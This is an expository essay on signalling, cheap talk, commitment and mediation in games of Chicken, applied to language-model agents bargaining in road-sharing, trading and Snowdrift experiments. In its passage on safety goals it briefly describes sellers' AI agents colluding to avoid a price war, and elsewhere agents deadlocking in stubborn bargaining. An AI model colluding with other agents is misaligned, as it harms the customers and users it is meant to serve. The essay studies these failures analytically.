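# Signalling and commitment between AI agents in games of Chicken, and whether communication makes the outcomes safer

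## The game of Chicken and the ways players can communicate

Chicken is a two-player game in which each player prefers to go straight while the other swerves, and both fare worst if neither swerves. The name comes from a contest in which two drivers head for each other on a narrow road, and whoever swerves is the "chicken". Biologists call the same game Hawk-Dove, and others call it Snowdrift. Writers on nuclear strategy have long used it to illustrate brinkmanship, and it fits any dispute in which each side would rather give way than collide, but would much prefer the other to give way. AI agents have begun to bargain on people's behalf, and some of their disputes are games of Chicken. The agents can usually exchange messages before they act, and they may also be able to commit themselves in advance or follow a third party's advice.

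Zhou, Chen and Li (2026), in *Sharing the Road*, put two language-model agents into a dispute of roughly this kind. Both agents ran on Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, and one represented the autonomous vehicles on a road while the other represented the human-driven ones. In each round, each agent claimed a share of the road for its side. If the claims added up to no more than the whole road, each side got its claim. Otherwise the agents tried again, up to a limit of five rounds in total, and every extra round took a tenth off the value of the final share. If the fifth round also failed, a fixed rule divided the road in proportion to traffic.

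In one run, autonomous vehicles made up seven ninths of the traffic, and the researchers had told both agents to get as much road as they could. The autonomous side opened at 0.85 and the human side at 0.30. Over the five rounds, the autonomous side came down to 0.65 and the human side went up to 0.50, both in steps of 0.05, so their claims summed to 1.15 in every round. The fallback rule then gave them 0.78 and 0.22, worth only about 0.51 and 0.146 after the delay. Both sides would have done better if the autonomous side had settled at the start for the 0.70 that its opponent's claim left free, or if the human side had backed down at once to 0.15, though in that case the human side would have barely gained.

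Deadlocks like this were common. A companion paper, *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026), reports 330 failures in 1,080 negotiations. In every failure, an agent responded at least once to a pushy or dismissive message by raising its claim. This happened in only 2.7% of the agreements. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because an agent cannot raise its claim before the second round and many of the successful negotiations ended in the first. One small model produced all of these negotiations, so the rates are weak evidence about stronger models.

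### The working example

The working example is a much smaller game that keeps the essential features. Its payoffs, shown below, come from an illustration in Robert Aumann's *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987). The first number in each cell is your payoff, and the second is the other player's.

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| You swerve | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
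| You go straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 (crash) |

Going straight gives you a payoff of 7 rather than 6 if the other player swerves, but swerving gives you 2 rather than 0 if the other player goes straight. So there are two outcomes in which neither player gains by changing course alone (Nash equilibria), and in each of them one player swerves and the other goes straight. Both players swerving gives the highest total payoff, but it is not an equilibrium because each player would gain by going straight instead. The two equilibria are mirror images, so the payoffs don't determine who should yield, and two players who each expect the other to yield will crash.

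The game also has a symmetric solution, the mixed equilibrium, in which each player randomises so that the other does equally well by swerving or going straight. Let p be the probability that the other player goes straight. The expected payoff is 6(1 − p) + 2p, or 6 − 4p, for swerving and 7(1 − p) for going straight. The two are equal at p = 1/3. If each player goes straight a third of the time, they crash in 1/9 of games, both swerve in 4/9, and exactly one swerves in the remaining 4/9. Each player's expected payoff is 14/3, or about 4.67.

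In theory, making the crash worse leaves both players safer and better off. If the crash payoff is c instead of 0, the same calculation gives p = 1/(3 − c). At c = −20, each player goes straight with probability 1/23, a crash happens on average once in 529 games, and each player's expected payoff is about 5.83.

This result is an unreliable guide because it assumes that players adjust their behaviour to the new stakes, and agents trained or prompted in some other setting may not. If both kept going straight a third of the time with a crash payoff of −20, each would have an expected payoff of about 2.44. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), a benchmark for language models, includes a version of Chicken with a worse collision to test whether higher stakes affect risk-taking. The table also fixes what each side can win, which is seldom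 fixed in real disputes. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) models players who choose how much to demand. When conflict would be more harmful, the opponent is willing to surrender more to avoid it, which makes a challenge more tempting. In this model, making conflict more harmful can therefore make it more likely, although very high levels of harm eventually make it less likely.

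### Chicken, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt

Chicken is often discussed alongside two other games, and results from one are easily applied to another by mistake. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by being tough whatever the other does, although both do better when both yield than when both are tough. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other does, but would rather chase a hare than hunt the stag alone. "Tough" here means going straight in Chicken, defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma and chasing the hare in the Stag Hunt. Rearranging the four payoffs in the working example produces all three games.

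| Game | Both yield | Only you are tough | Only you yield | Both tough | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 6 | 7 | 2 | 0 | One yields, the other is tough |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 7 | 0 | 2 | Both tough |
| Stag Hunt | 7 | 6 | 0 | 2 | Both yield, or both tough |

In Chicken, a player facing a tough opponent gets 2 by yielding and 0 by staying tough. The Prisoner's Dilemma swaps these two payoffs and keeps the others the same, so a player facing a tough opponent no longer has any reason to yield.

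The most important factor for communication is how the other side's toughness affects your own incentive to be tough. In Chicken, toughness gains you 1 against a player who yields and loses you 2 against a player who doesn't. Economists call such actions strategic substitutes, because yielding becomes more attractive as the other side gets tougher. In the Stag Hunt, toughness loses you 1 against a yielding player and gains you 2 against a tough one. The actions are therefore strategic complements, meaning that the other side's toughness increases your incentive to be tough.

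Baliga and Sjöström, in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, put this into one line. Suppose a hawkish act costs c, brings a benefit μ if the other side is dovish, and spares you a loss d that you would suffer by being dovish against a hawk. If the other side is hawkish with probability p, the net gain from being hawkish yourself is μ − c + (d − μ)p. Actions are complements when d is larger than μ and substitutes when it is smaller. Subtract 6 from every entry of the working example and it fits this form, with μ = 7, c = 6 and d = 4. The net gain is 1 − 3p, which is zero at p = 1/3, the mixed equilibrium again. (The Prisoner's Dilemma can fall on either side of the line. Toughness always pays there, and only the size of the gain varies.)

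Conflict has different causes in the Stag Hunt and Chicken. In a Stag Hunt, players attack because they fear the other side will, so reassurance helps. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) studies a version in which neither player knows how costly the other finds aggression. For some settings of the costs, players who cannot communicate are certain to attack, but exchanging free messages can bring the probability of peace close to one, as long as the benefit of catching the other side off guard is small. In Chicken, players attack because they are not afraid enough, so saying "don't worry, I will swerve" encourages the other player to go straight. Uncertainty also affects the two games differently, since it feeds the spiral of fear in the Stag Hunt but can restrain greed in games of strategic substitutes such as Chicken.

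The effect of messages from outsiders reverses in the same way. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* models a third party who knows one player's true preferences and makes a public statement before play. When actions are strategic complements, as in a Stag Hunt, only a hawkish outsider can influence the outcome, and the statement makes both players more aggressive. When they are substitutes, as in Chicken, only a dovish outsider can influence it. For example, a peace rally in one country persuades that country's leader to back down and makes the opponent more hawkish. So an experiment in which talk restores cooperation in a Stag Hunt is weak evidence about the effect of talk in Chicken. The deadlock over road space looks like a case of substitutes, since each concession from one agent came with a higher claim from the other. However, the agent that raised its claims wrote in its private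 notes that it did so to show resolve.

### Five ways to communicate

Players can do several quite different things before they act, and ordinary language lumps most of them together as "signalling".

Cheap talk consists of messages that don't commit anyone to an action or change the payoffs. For example, an agent that writes "I will go straight" remains free to swerve. Such messages can affect the outcome only by changing what the other agent believes. The notes that the road-sharing agents attached to their claims were cheap talk, but the claims themselves were not, because two compatible claims immediately settled the outcome. An agent using cheap talk can announce one action and take another, and the difference between the two is called the signal-action gap.

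A costly signal is an act that is informative because it requires a sacrifice that a less resolved player would not make. For example, mobilising troops at great expense over a border dispute is evidence that a government cares about the border, whereas a speech would not be.

A commitment removes or penalises some of a player's own later options. The standard example is a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window in full view of the other driver. Thomas Schelling, whose work on bargaining and nuclear strategy shaped the field, called this a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice", a phrase that Baliga and Sjöström take as their starting point. A commitment is credible if the other side believes that the player will keep it. In the working example, a player who alone makes a credible commitment to go straight gets 7. A race to commit first is dangerous because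 each player gets 0 if both make that commitment.

A conditional commitment is a binding rule that makes a player's action depend on what the other side does or commits to. For example, an agent might run a program that swerves if the other agent's program will swerve too, and otherwise goes straight. Threats can take the same form, as in Baliga and Sjöström's bargaining model, where challengers bind themselves to fight unless the opponent concedes.

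A mediator is a third party that recommends actions to the players, or acts for them if they agree. For example, a traffic controller might wave one car through and hold the other back, or a computer program might send each player a private suggestion. Aumann formalized the idea of private suggestions.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists commitment and trust among seven factors that can lead groups of AI agents to fail. Without credible promises, agents miss deals that would benefit everyone, but the ability to bind themselves also lets them extort others and can leave them stuck with a commitment made by mistake.

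### What "safer" can mean

The most obvious way for a mechanism to make the game safer is to reduce the number of crashes. It might also make each crash less damaging, raise the players' joint payoff, divide that payoff more evenly, or protect people outside the game, but these goals often conflict.

In the road-sharing experiment, the agreement rate rose from 32% to 99% when Zhou and colleagues told both agents to be fair instead of aggressive and gave them basic facts about traffic. The fair agents tended to concede too much, though, and left road space that nobody claimed. Only 73% of their agreements used more than four fifths of the road, compared with 98% of the aggressive pairs' agreements. The fair pairs still reached more agreements above that threshold, 98 out of 135 talks against 42 for the aggressive pairs.

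A market with no deadlock can still be lopsided. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded real belongings for 69 of the company's employees and closed 186 deals in the main run. In parallel runs, some people had a stronger model as their agent and others had a weaker one. For the same item, the stronger model sold for $2.68 more on average and bought for $2.45 less, and the median price was $12. The people with the weaker agent did not notice, and rated their deals as fair as everyone else's. This was friendly haggling among colleagues, not Chicken, but it suggests that users' satisfaction is poor evidence of an even split.

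Agents can harm outsiders by getting stuck in a standoff, and also by avoiding one. Miami New Times described a video of two driverless Waymo taxis that sat motionless at a Miami Beach intersection while traffic built up behind them. In San Francisco, three Waymos blocked a dead-end street and kept people from leaving, according to ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025). These were probably failures of coordination between cars with the same goal, which Hammond and colleagues distinguish from conflict between agents with different goals. They also name a third kind of failure, collusion, in which agents cooperate where society wants them to compete. For example, if two sellers' agents learn to avoid a price war, which is the equivalent of a crash in Chicken, their customers pay higher prices.

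Fewer crashes can mean lower payoffs for the players, even when no outsiders are involved and the odds are even. In the working example, the two players could toss a public coin and have the loser yield. (Players without a shared coin can construct a fair one by exchanging messages.) Neither gains by disobeying the result. The loser knows that the winner will go straight, and prefers 2 for yielding to 0 for crashing, while the winner prefers 7 for going straight to 6 for yielding as well. Aumann points out that a coin toss would not work in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the player whose turn it is to yield does better by refusing. In Chicken, the coin ends crashes altogether, but each player expects (7 + 2)/2, or 4.5, which is less than the 4.67 they expect without communicating.

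The coin gives the players less than silent play because it prevents them from both swerving as well as from crashing. Silent players both swerve in 4/9 of games and collect 6 each. A mediator who keeps each recommendation private can give them more than either method, through what Aumann calls a correlated equilibrium. If the players adjust to a worse crash, the coin still gives them less. At a crash payoff of −20, silent play is worth 5.83 to each of them and the coin 4.5. The coin is better than equilibrium play only if the crash is mild, with a payoff above 1/3. But if the agents keep going straight a third of the time whatever the crash payoff, then at −20 the coin is worth 4.5 to each of them and silent play only 2.44.

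## What non-binding messages can and cannot do in Chicken

An agent that announces "I will go straight" is not bound to do so, so the other agent needs another reason to believe it. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that such messages have no direct effect on payoffs but do affect them when listeners act on what they hear, and that a speaker who shares some of the listener's interests can lose by misleading them. The paper rejects both the common view among economists that these messages are worthless because lying carries no penalty and the opposing view that players who can talk will reach a good outcome. In Chicken, the players have few shared interests beyond avoiding a crash.

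### When a costless message is believable

Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to a statement about what the speaker will do. The statement is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, "I will cooperate" fails both tests. In the Stag Hunt table above, "I will hunt the stag" passes the first, because a hunter whose partner believes the message gets 7 from hunting the stag and only 6 from chasing the hare. It fails the second, because a hunter who secretly plans to chase the hare also wants the partner to hunt the stag, which gives the hunter 6 rather than 2. Aumann argued that this makes the promise worthless. Farrell and Rabin thought the argument had force but suspected that talk would still help the hunters a good deal.

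Both possible announcements in Chicken are self-committing, because you would want to carry out either one if the other player believed it. If they believe you will go straight, they swerve, and you get 7 by going straight but 6 by swerving. If they believe you will swerve, they go straight, and you get 2 by swerving but 0 by going straight. Neither announcement is self-signalling, because you want the other player to swerve whatever you plan to do. Even if you plan to swerve, you get 6 if they believe you will go straight and only 2 if they believe you will swerve. They therefore can't infer your plan from the fact that you want to convince them you will go straight.

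*Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk* (Baliga and Morris, 2002) reviews theory and experiments that mostly suggest passing the first test is enough when everyone knows the payoffs. The second test becomes decisive once one player has private information. In the paper's example, two firms each gain 100 from an investment, but only if both invest. Investing costs the second firm 90. It costs the first firm 90 with probability 4/5 and 110 with probability 1/5, and only the first firm knows which. Without talk, the second firm's expected gain from investing is at best 4/5 × 10 − 1/5 × 90 = −10, so neither firm invests.

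Now suppose the first firm announces its cost. If it loses 1 whenever the other firm invests, it tells the truth, and both invest when its cost is low. If it gains 1 instead, it claims to have a low cost even when its cost is high, so the other firm learns nothing from the announcement and nobody invests. Baliga and Morris prove more generally that no communication can take place when the listener has only two actions and every type of speaker prefers the same one. Chicken fits this description if one player privately knows how much a crash would hurt. That player wants the opponent to swerve whether a crash would hurt a little or a lot, so the opponent can't learn which is true from words alone.

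Communication avoids this problem in the Stag Hunt of *The Hobbesian Trap*, where both sides have private information. Baliga and Sjöström let each player say "Hawk" or "Dove" before acting. Very tough players and peaceable ones both say "Dove", which makes the opponent less likely to attack. Fairly tough players say "Hawk", which makes the opponent more likely to attack but lets them know for certain what the opponent will do. Two players who both say "Hawk" then stay peaceful, two who send different messages fight, and after two "Doves" only the very tough attack. The fairly tough players accept the higher risk of attack because they want to match the opponent's action. Chicken has no such players, because anyone whose choice depends on the opponent's action wants to do the opposite.

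### One round of announcements

Suppose both players in the working example simultaneously announce "straight" or "swerve", and then choose. If the announcements differ, each player does what they announced, which is an equilibrium. If the announcements match, nothing distinguishes the two players, so they fall back on the mixed equilibrium, worth 4.67 to each. Farrell, in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (1987), used this approach to study firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. In the working example, the choice of announcement becomes a game of its own:

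| | Other announces "swerve" | Other announces "straight" |
|---|---|---|
| You announce "swerve" | 4.67, 4.67 | 2, 7 |
| You announce "straight" | 7, 2 | 4.67, 4.67 |

Announcing "straight" is better in both columns, so both players announce it, learn nothing from each other's message, and crash in 1/9 of games, as they would without communicating. They would still announce "straight" if two announcements of "swerve" led both players to swerve, because 7 is more than 6. A worse crash would not change their announcements either, because the mixed equilibrium is worth 6 − 4p, where p is the probability that the other player goes straight, and this is always more than the 2 that a player gets by conceding.

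The result changes in the Battle of the Sexes, where a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different venues. Suppose each gets 2 at their own favourite venue, 1 at the other's favourite and 0 if they go to different places. In the mixed equilibrium, each goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 2/3. Someone who concedes to the other's choice gets 1, so conceding is better than disagreeing. If the couple announce their plans under Farrell's rules, each announces their own favourite with probability 4/5 and the other's favourite otherwise. This reduces the chance that they end up apart from 56% to 38% and raises each person's expected payoff from 0.67 to 0.93.

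Talk helps here but does not solve the problem. Farrell found more generally that even a small conflict of interest prevents complete coordination in this symmetric equilibrium. Later results for such games are more encouraging. In *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values*, Heller and Kuzmics (2020) consider equilibria that would survive any further chance to talk and renegotiate, and find that players in them never miscoordinate. The players in their model all want to meet, although they disagree about where.

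The difference between the two games comes down to the sign of one payoff, B. In Farrell's entry game, a firm gets B if it stays out while its rival enters, and zero if both stay out. The mixed equilibrium is worth pB, where p is the probability that the rival enters. Rasmusen (2001), in *Notes on Item 30*, points out that Farrell's argument depends on B being positive, which is a special assumption because a firm that stays out would ordinarily be expected to get zero whatever its rival does. When B is positive, conceding is worth more than pB, so firms have a reason to back down. Subtracting 6 from every payoff in the working example gives it the same form, with B = −4. Conceding is then worth −4, which is less than the average of −4/3 from disagreement.

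Longer conversations face the same obstacle. Farrell and Rabin cite a result of Rabin's that, with enough rounds of talk, each player can expect at least what they would get in the other's favourite equilibrium, because they can always give up and say "You choose." In Chicken this guarantees only 2, which is less than players can expect without talking. *The power and limits of sequential communication in coordination games* (2019) considers several forms of talk, including free-form chat in which players take turns. It assumes that players ignore everything they have said unless they reach an agreement that leaves neither worse off. The model predicts that, for players with ordinary preferences, talk works in the Battle of the Sexes but is futile in Chicken. The paper's experiments strongly supported the model's predictions.

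In the same model, raising a payoff can lower the players' average payoff. If both swerving pays 1.9 instead of 6 in the working example, disagreement is worth 1.97 to each player. A player would therefore accept 2 for yielding, and if each is equally likely to be the one who yields, they average 4.5. If both swerving pays 2.1, disagreement is worth 2.03, so neither player will accept 2 and both are left with 2.03.

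Talk is useless in the theory partly because players who disagree are assumed to go on to play the mixed equilibrium, where they still do fairly well. Real agents may be more stubborn. If each goes straight with probability r after a disagreement, each expects 6 − 3r − 3r², which falls below 2, the payoff from conceding, once r exceeds about 0.76. Against an agent that nearly always follows through on "straight", conceding is the better choice and the announcement carries information.

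### Tossing a coin by message

Players can still use non-binding messages to prevent crashes if the messages are not about their intentions. For example, agents A and B could each send a 0 or a 1 at the same time, under a rule that A yields if the digits match and B yields if they differ. Farrell and Rabin describe the same device for the Battle of the Sexes, with the words "odd" and "even".

If B picks at random, A yields half the time whichever digit it sends, so A gains nothing by favouring one. The same is true of B if A picks at random. Once both digits have arrived, they work like the public coin toss described earlier, so the agents never crash and each has an expected payoff of 4.5. The digits work where announcements failed because neither digit favours its sender, so neither agent has a reason to exaggerate.

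However, someone has to get both agents to accept the rule. Farrell and Rabin doubt that ordinary conversation produces fair arrangements like this, and expect each player to argue for their own preferred outcome. Both players also have a reason to refuse, since the coin is worth slightly less to them than the mixed equilibrium. But by the formula above, the coin is better for both if each would otherwise go straight more than about 37% of the time, compared with 33% in the mixed equilibrium. Building in the coin makes sense for developers who aren't sure their agents will play the equilibrium exactly, and for anyone who cares about bystanders.

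The rule is also vulnerable to timing. If B sees A's digit before replying, B can copy it, and A has to yield every time. The agents still never crash as long as A follows the rule, but A gets 2 and B gets 7. An agent that foresees this has good reason to reject the rule and treat the digits as noise. Ignoring messages is always consistent with equilibrium, as Farrell and Rabin note, and if both agents do so, they again crash in 1/9 of games.

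Agents that exchange messages in turn, as chat systems usually do, therefore need an extra safeguard. In a standard cryptographic method, each agent first sends a sealed version of its digit that it cannot alter later, and opens it only after both sealed digits have arrived. The rule must also count a refusal to open as yielding, or the losing agent will refuse to open its digit.

### Public messages from outsiders

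Someone who isn't playing can also try to influence the game. Baliga and Sjöström found in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* that only a hawkish outsider can do this with public statements in a Stag Hunt, and only a dovish one can in Chicken. This is because everyone knows whether the outsider is a hawk or a dove, but the outsider also knows how much being tough would reduce player A's payoff, and player B doesn't.

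An informative statement must have at least two versions, one of which makes B tougher than the other does. Hawkish and dovish outsiders both want B to be gentle, so they will use the version that toughens B only if it also moves A in the direction they want. In a Stag Hunt, A gets tougher when B does, so only a hawk would use that version. In Chicken, A backs down when B gets tougher, so only a dove would. A hawkish outsider in Chicken would always choose the version that keeps B gentle, because it also keeps A tough, so B would hear the same statement every time and learn nothing from it.

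In the Stag Hunt, every type of A and B would be better off without the hawk. The hawk provokes B when A is a moderate who would otherwise have stayed peaceful. The hawk's silence also does harm, because B infers from it that A is not one of these moderates and becomes more suspicious than if the hawk had never existed.

In Chicken, the dove speaks up when A is moderately tough, meaning that A is ready to go straight but would back down against a tough opponent. The statement reveals that A will yield, so B goes straight unless B prefers to yield even against someone who yields. The dove's presence makes every type of A worse off and every type of B better off. Baliga and Sjöström could not say in general whether the dove makes peace more likely.

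The working example illustrates the size of the effect if each player's private cost of toughness is equally likely to be anywhere from 2 to 10, instead of fixed at 6, and the other numbers stay the same. With no outsider, each player is tough 45% of the time and both are tough in 20.7% of games. With a dovish outsider, A is tough 39% of the time and B 48%, and both are tough in 18.3% of games. Crashes become about a ninth rarer, but A is worse off. The general results still hold if there is a little uncertainty about whether B sees the game as Chicken or as a Stag Hunt, but not if there is a lot.

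### Experiments with people

Duffy and Feltovich, in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (2000), compared messages with evidence about past behaviour. Groups of 20 people, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, played ten rounds each of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a Stag Hunt and Chicken, with a new opponent every round. In Chicken, a player earned 80 points for going straight against a swerver, 70 if both swerved, 50 for swerving alone and 40 for a crash. Each point gave a 1% chance of winning a dollar. In the mixed equilibrium, players go straight half the time and crash in a quarter of games.

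From the second round on, the computer picked one player in each pair as the sender and the other as the receiver. In some sessions, the sender told the receiver which action they intended to take. In others, the receiver saw what the sender had done in the previous round against a different player. Players in control sessions got neither kind of information.

Duffy and Feltovich (2006), in *Words, Deeds, and Lies*, followed this up with 12 more sessions in which receivers saw both the message and the previous action. In half of them, receivers also saw the sender's previous message, so they could tell whether the sender had lied last time. The rates of swerving and coordination in the two studies imply the following outcomes in Chicken:

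| What the receiver saw | Both swerved | One swerved | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.0% | 47.5% | 22.5% |
| Message | 29.8% | 53.2% | 17.0% |
| Previous action | 41.5% | 43.8% | 14.8% |
| Message and previous action | 32.4% | 50.7% | 17.0% |
| Message, previous action and previous message | 35.5% | 49.8% | 14.7% |

Messages alone significantly increased the share of games in which exactly one player swerved, but not average payoffs. Seeing past actions did more for safety, significantly raising both payoffs and the overall rate of swerving, and the extra swerving was mostly mutual. In theory, mutual swerving can be part of an equilibrium of the repeated game when others can see what a player did last time, but non-binding messages don't have that effect. Adding messages to past actions brought no further improvement, and neither of the combined treatments differed significantly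 from the control in Chicken.

Messages in the first study predicted senders' actions poorly. Senders who said they would swerve did so 62% of the time, and those who said they would go straight swerved 57% of the time. In Chicken, 54% of messages were true, compared with 89% in a version of the Stag Hunt that passed both of Farrell and Rabin's tests. Receivers swerved 62% of the time after hearing "swerve" but only 30% of the time after hearing "straight", even though swerving was the safe reply to "straight". With only four sessions, this difference was not statistically significant.

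Senders were more honest when receivers could see their record. In the second study, 73% of messages in Chicken were true when receivers could see the sender's last action, and 81% when they could also catch lies. Sometimes a sender's message conflicted with their last action, for example when a sender who had just gone straight promised to swerve. Pairs were then less likely to end up with exactly one player swerving than when the two signals were consistent, but their payoffs were about the same.

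Better information helped receivers surprisingly little. When senders had announced "straight" and gone straight in the previous round, and now announced it again, they went straight in 163 of 165 cases. Yet 56 of the 165 receivers also went straight, so at least 54 of these games ended in a crash that the receiver could have predicted. Receivers swerved 66% of the time against these senders and 65% of the time against senders with an equally consistent record of swerving. Duffy and Feltovich explain this as a conflict between self-interest, which favours doing the opposite of what the sender does, and reciprocity, which favours doing the same. The low stakes may also have mattered, since a crash cost the receiver only ten cents more on average than yielding did, and people facing a real collision would presumably be more attentive.

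Who gets to speak also seems to matter. In the master's thesis *Cheap talk in the game of chicken* (Espie, 2015), 180 participants played an investment version of Chicken in pairs, with messages from neither player, one player or both. Neither one-way nor two-way messages significantly increased the share of games that ended in one of the two equilibria. But lone senders used their messages to take charge of the game, while pairs in which both players sent messages became more cooperative, even though mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium.

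Face-to-face discussion between groups was much less successful at preventing conflict in Chicken than in a game driven by fear. In *Between-Group Communication and Conflict Resolution in Assurance and Chicken Games* (Bornstein and Gilula, 2003), teams of three talked among themselves, met the opposing team, and then talked among themselves again. Each member then decided privately whether to join their team's effort against the other. Nobody joined in the assurance game, a relative of the Stag Hunt in which teams compete only out of fear, but 78% joined in Chicken, where the motive was greed.

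## Language-model agents that talk before they act

Most language models play Chicken cautiously when they cannot exchange messages. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* tested 25 models from seven developers on the ordinary game and its higher-stakes version. Its index of how often a model chose the risky option was below 0.09 for 20 of the 25 models. The paper suggests that training discourages extreme outputs.

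If two such models met, and each independently went straight in 9% of rounds, they would crash in fewer than one round in a hundred, so communication could not prevent many crashes. In the working example, each would average about 5.7 per round, well above the 4.67 of the mixed equilibrium. Against an agent that always went straight, however, such a model would average only about 1.8, while its opponent would average about 6.4.

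The paper does not report results for the two versions of Chicken separately, so it does not show whether models swerve more when the crash is worse. Players this cautious would lose little by not adjusting. With a crash payoff of −20 in the working example, two agents that still went straight 9% of the time would average about 5.5 each, close to the mixed-equilibrium payoff of 5.83.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the low index. The nine most advanced models played only against fixed strategies, with one trial for each, so the study has no data on how they play against each other. Models from the same developer can also change a lot between versions, so a model's successor might play Chicken differently. In games of the Prisoner's Dilemma type, cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it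 rose from 8.3% to 56.8%.

### Ten rounds of Snowdrift

The most detailed evidence on messages comes from models that crash far more often. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) used small versions, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, of four open-weight models: Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2. These are much weaker than the leading models of 2026.

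Two copies of the same model played ten rounds of one of four games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt, Snowdrift (another name for Chicken) or Harmony, where cooperating is best whatever the other player does. Each prompt gave the payoffs but not the name of the game, and described the game either as a neutral interaction or as one between business rivals, companies negotiating environmental policy, friends, colleagues or nations. The agents did not know how many rounds they would play.

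Half of the pairs played without communicating. In the other half, each agent independently wrote one short sentence at the start of every round, then read the other's before choosing an action. The experiment included 100 pairs for every combination of model, game, framing and condition, or 19,200 pairs in all.

In Snowdrift, each agent got 3 points if both yielded and nothing for a crash. If only one yielded, it got 1 point and the other got 5. The total is 6 points whether one agent yields or both do, so a pair's average payoff depends only on how often it crashes. In the mixed equilibrium, each agent would go straight two thirds of the time. The results looked quite different:

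| Snowdrift | Mixed equilibrium | Silence | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both yielded | 11.1% | 48.3% | 75.3% |
| One yielded | 44.4% | 26.6% | 18.3% |
| Crash | 44.4% | 25.2% | 6.4% |
| Average payoff per round | 1.67 | 2.25 | 2.81 |
| Agent changed its action since the last round | 44.4% | 73.6% | 22.0% |

Crashes fell by three quarters, which accounts for the entire increase in payoff. Farrell's model of simultaneous announcements would not have predicted this. Conceding to an agent that announces "straight" is worth 1 point here, and disagreement is worth 1.67, so neither agent should back down and talk should achieve nothing. However, this argument starts from an equilibrium that the silent models were already far from, and they played ten rounds rather than one.

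Lorè and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether messages make agents more predictable, so they measured how often an agent switched actions between consecutive rounds (last row of the table). Averaged over all four games, switching fell from 63.8% to 18.9% with messages. The drop was largest in Snowdrift, at 51.6 percentage points. Messages significantly reduced switching in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and framing, and increased it in five, all of them between friends or colleagues. One of the five was Falcon playing Snowdrift with a friend.

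### Why steadier play isn't necessarily safer

An agent that goes straight every time never switches, and two such agents crash in every round. Agents that take turns switch every time and never crash. The rate of switching therefore says nothing by itself about safety, as some simple patterns of play in the working example illustrate:

| Pattern | Switching | Crashes | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
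| Both always swerve | 0% | 0% | 6, 6 |
| One always swerves, the other always goes straight | 0% | 0% | 2, 7 |
| Both always go straight | 0% | 100% | 0, 0 |
| They take turns to go straight | 100% | 0% | 4.5, 4.5 |
| Both alternate in step | 100% | 50% | 3, 3 |
| Each goes straight at random a third of the time | 44% | 11% | 4.67, 4.67 |

In the experiment, messages reduced switching and crashes together because of the particular way in which two of the models had been failing. Since payoffs in this version of Snowdrift depend only on crashes, each model's average payoff reveals its crash rate:

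| Model | Switching, silence | Switching, messages | Crashes, silence | Crashes, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.5% | 12.6% | 43.5% | 2.8% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 98.5% | 19.1% | 38.6% | 9.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 53.8% | 25.8% | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 42.5% | 30.3% | 6.5% | 4.5% |

Qwen and Granite account for 93% of the reduction in crashes. When the agents could not communicate, both changed their action after every round in 97% of Qwen's pairs and 88% of Granite's. In most of these pairs, the two agents switched together, both yielding in one round and crashing in the next. Only 12% of Qwen's alternating pairs and 20% of Granite's took turns yielding. In this game, taking turns gives as high a payoff as both agents yielding every round.

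These crashes are odd because neither agent was holding out for the other to give in, and either could have broken the cycle by repeating its last move. Two copies of a model with the same instructions and the same past moves will tend to make the same move next. The models may also be avoiding the letter they wrote last. Lorè and colleagues raise this possibility but did not rule it out, since they always labelled the options A and B and listed them in the same order. The cross-provider study varied both the labels and the order.

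Gemma and Falcon are probably a better guide to how messages affect agents without this quirk. Their crash rates fell by about 3 and 2 percentage points, respectively. Both effects are statistically significant but much smaller than the average for all four models.

### Messages that were not announcements

The prompts instructed agents not to disclose their intended action or strategy in their messages, for example by writing "I will go straight". The experiment therefore tested whether a line of general talk changes how models play, not the effect of the kind of announcement that Farrell analysed.

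To find out how the messages worked, Lorè and colleagues replayed decisions from the games with communication. They kept the earlier history fixed, altered only the latest message, and read off the probability that the model gave to each action. Suppose an agent yields with probability p in one round and q in the next. The chance that its two choices differ is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = (p − q)² + p(1 − p) + q(1 − q).

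The first term on the right measures how far the agent's inclination moved between rounds, and the other two measure how undecided it was in each. An agent that yields with probability 0.9 in one round and 0.1 in the next has an 82% chance of switching, mostly because its inclination moved. An agent that stays at 0.5 has a 50% chance of switching, entirely because of indecision.

Across the four games, reading the partner's real message lowered Qwen's expected switching by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message. About 8.7 points of this came from less indecision and 4.2 from steadier inclinations. But four irrelevant statements, beginning with "The sky is blue", also lowered expected switching, by 7.4 points. Presenting Qwen's own message as the partner's lowered it by 13.1 points, so the partner's actual words reduced switching no more than Qwen's own did.

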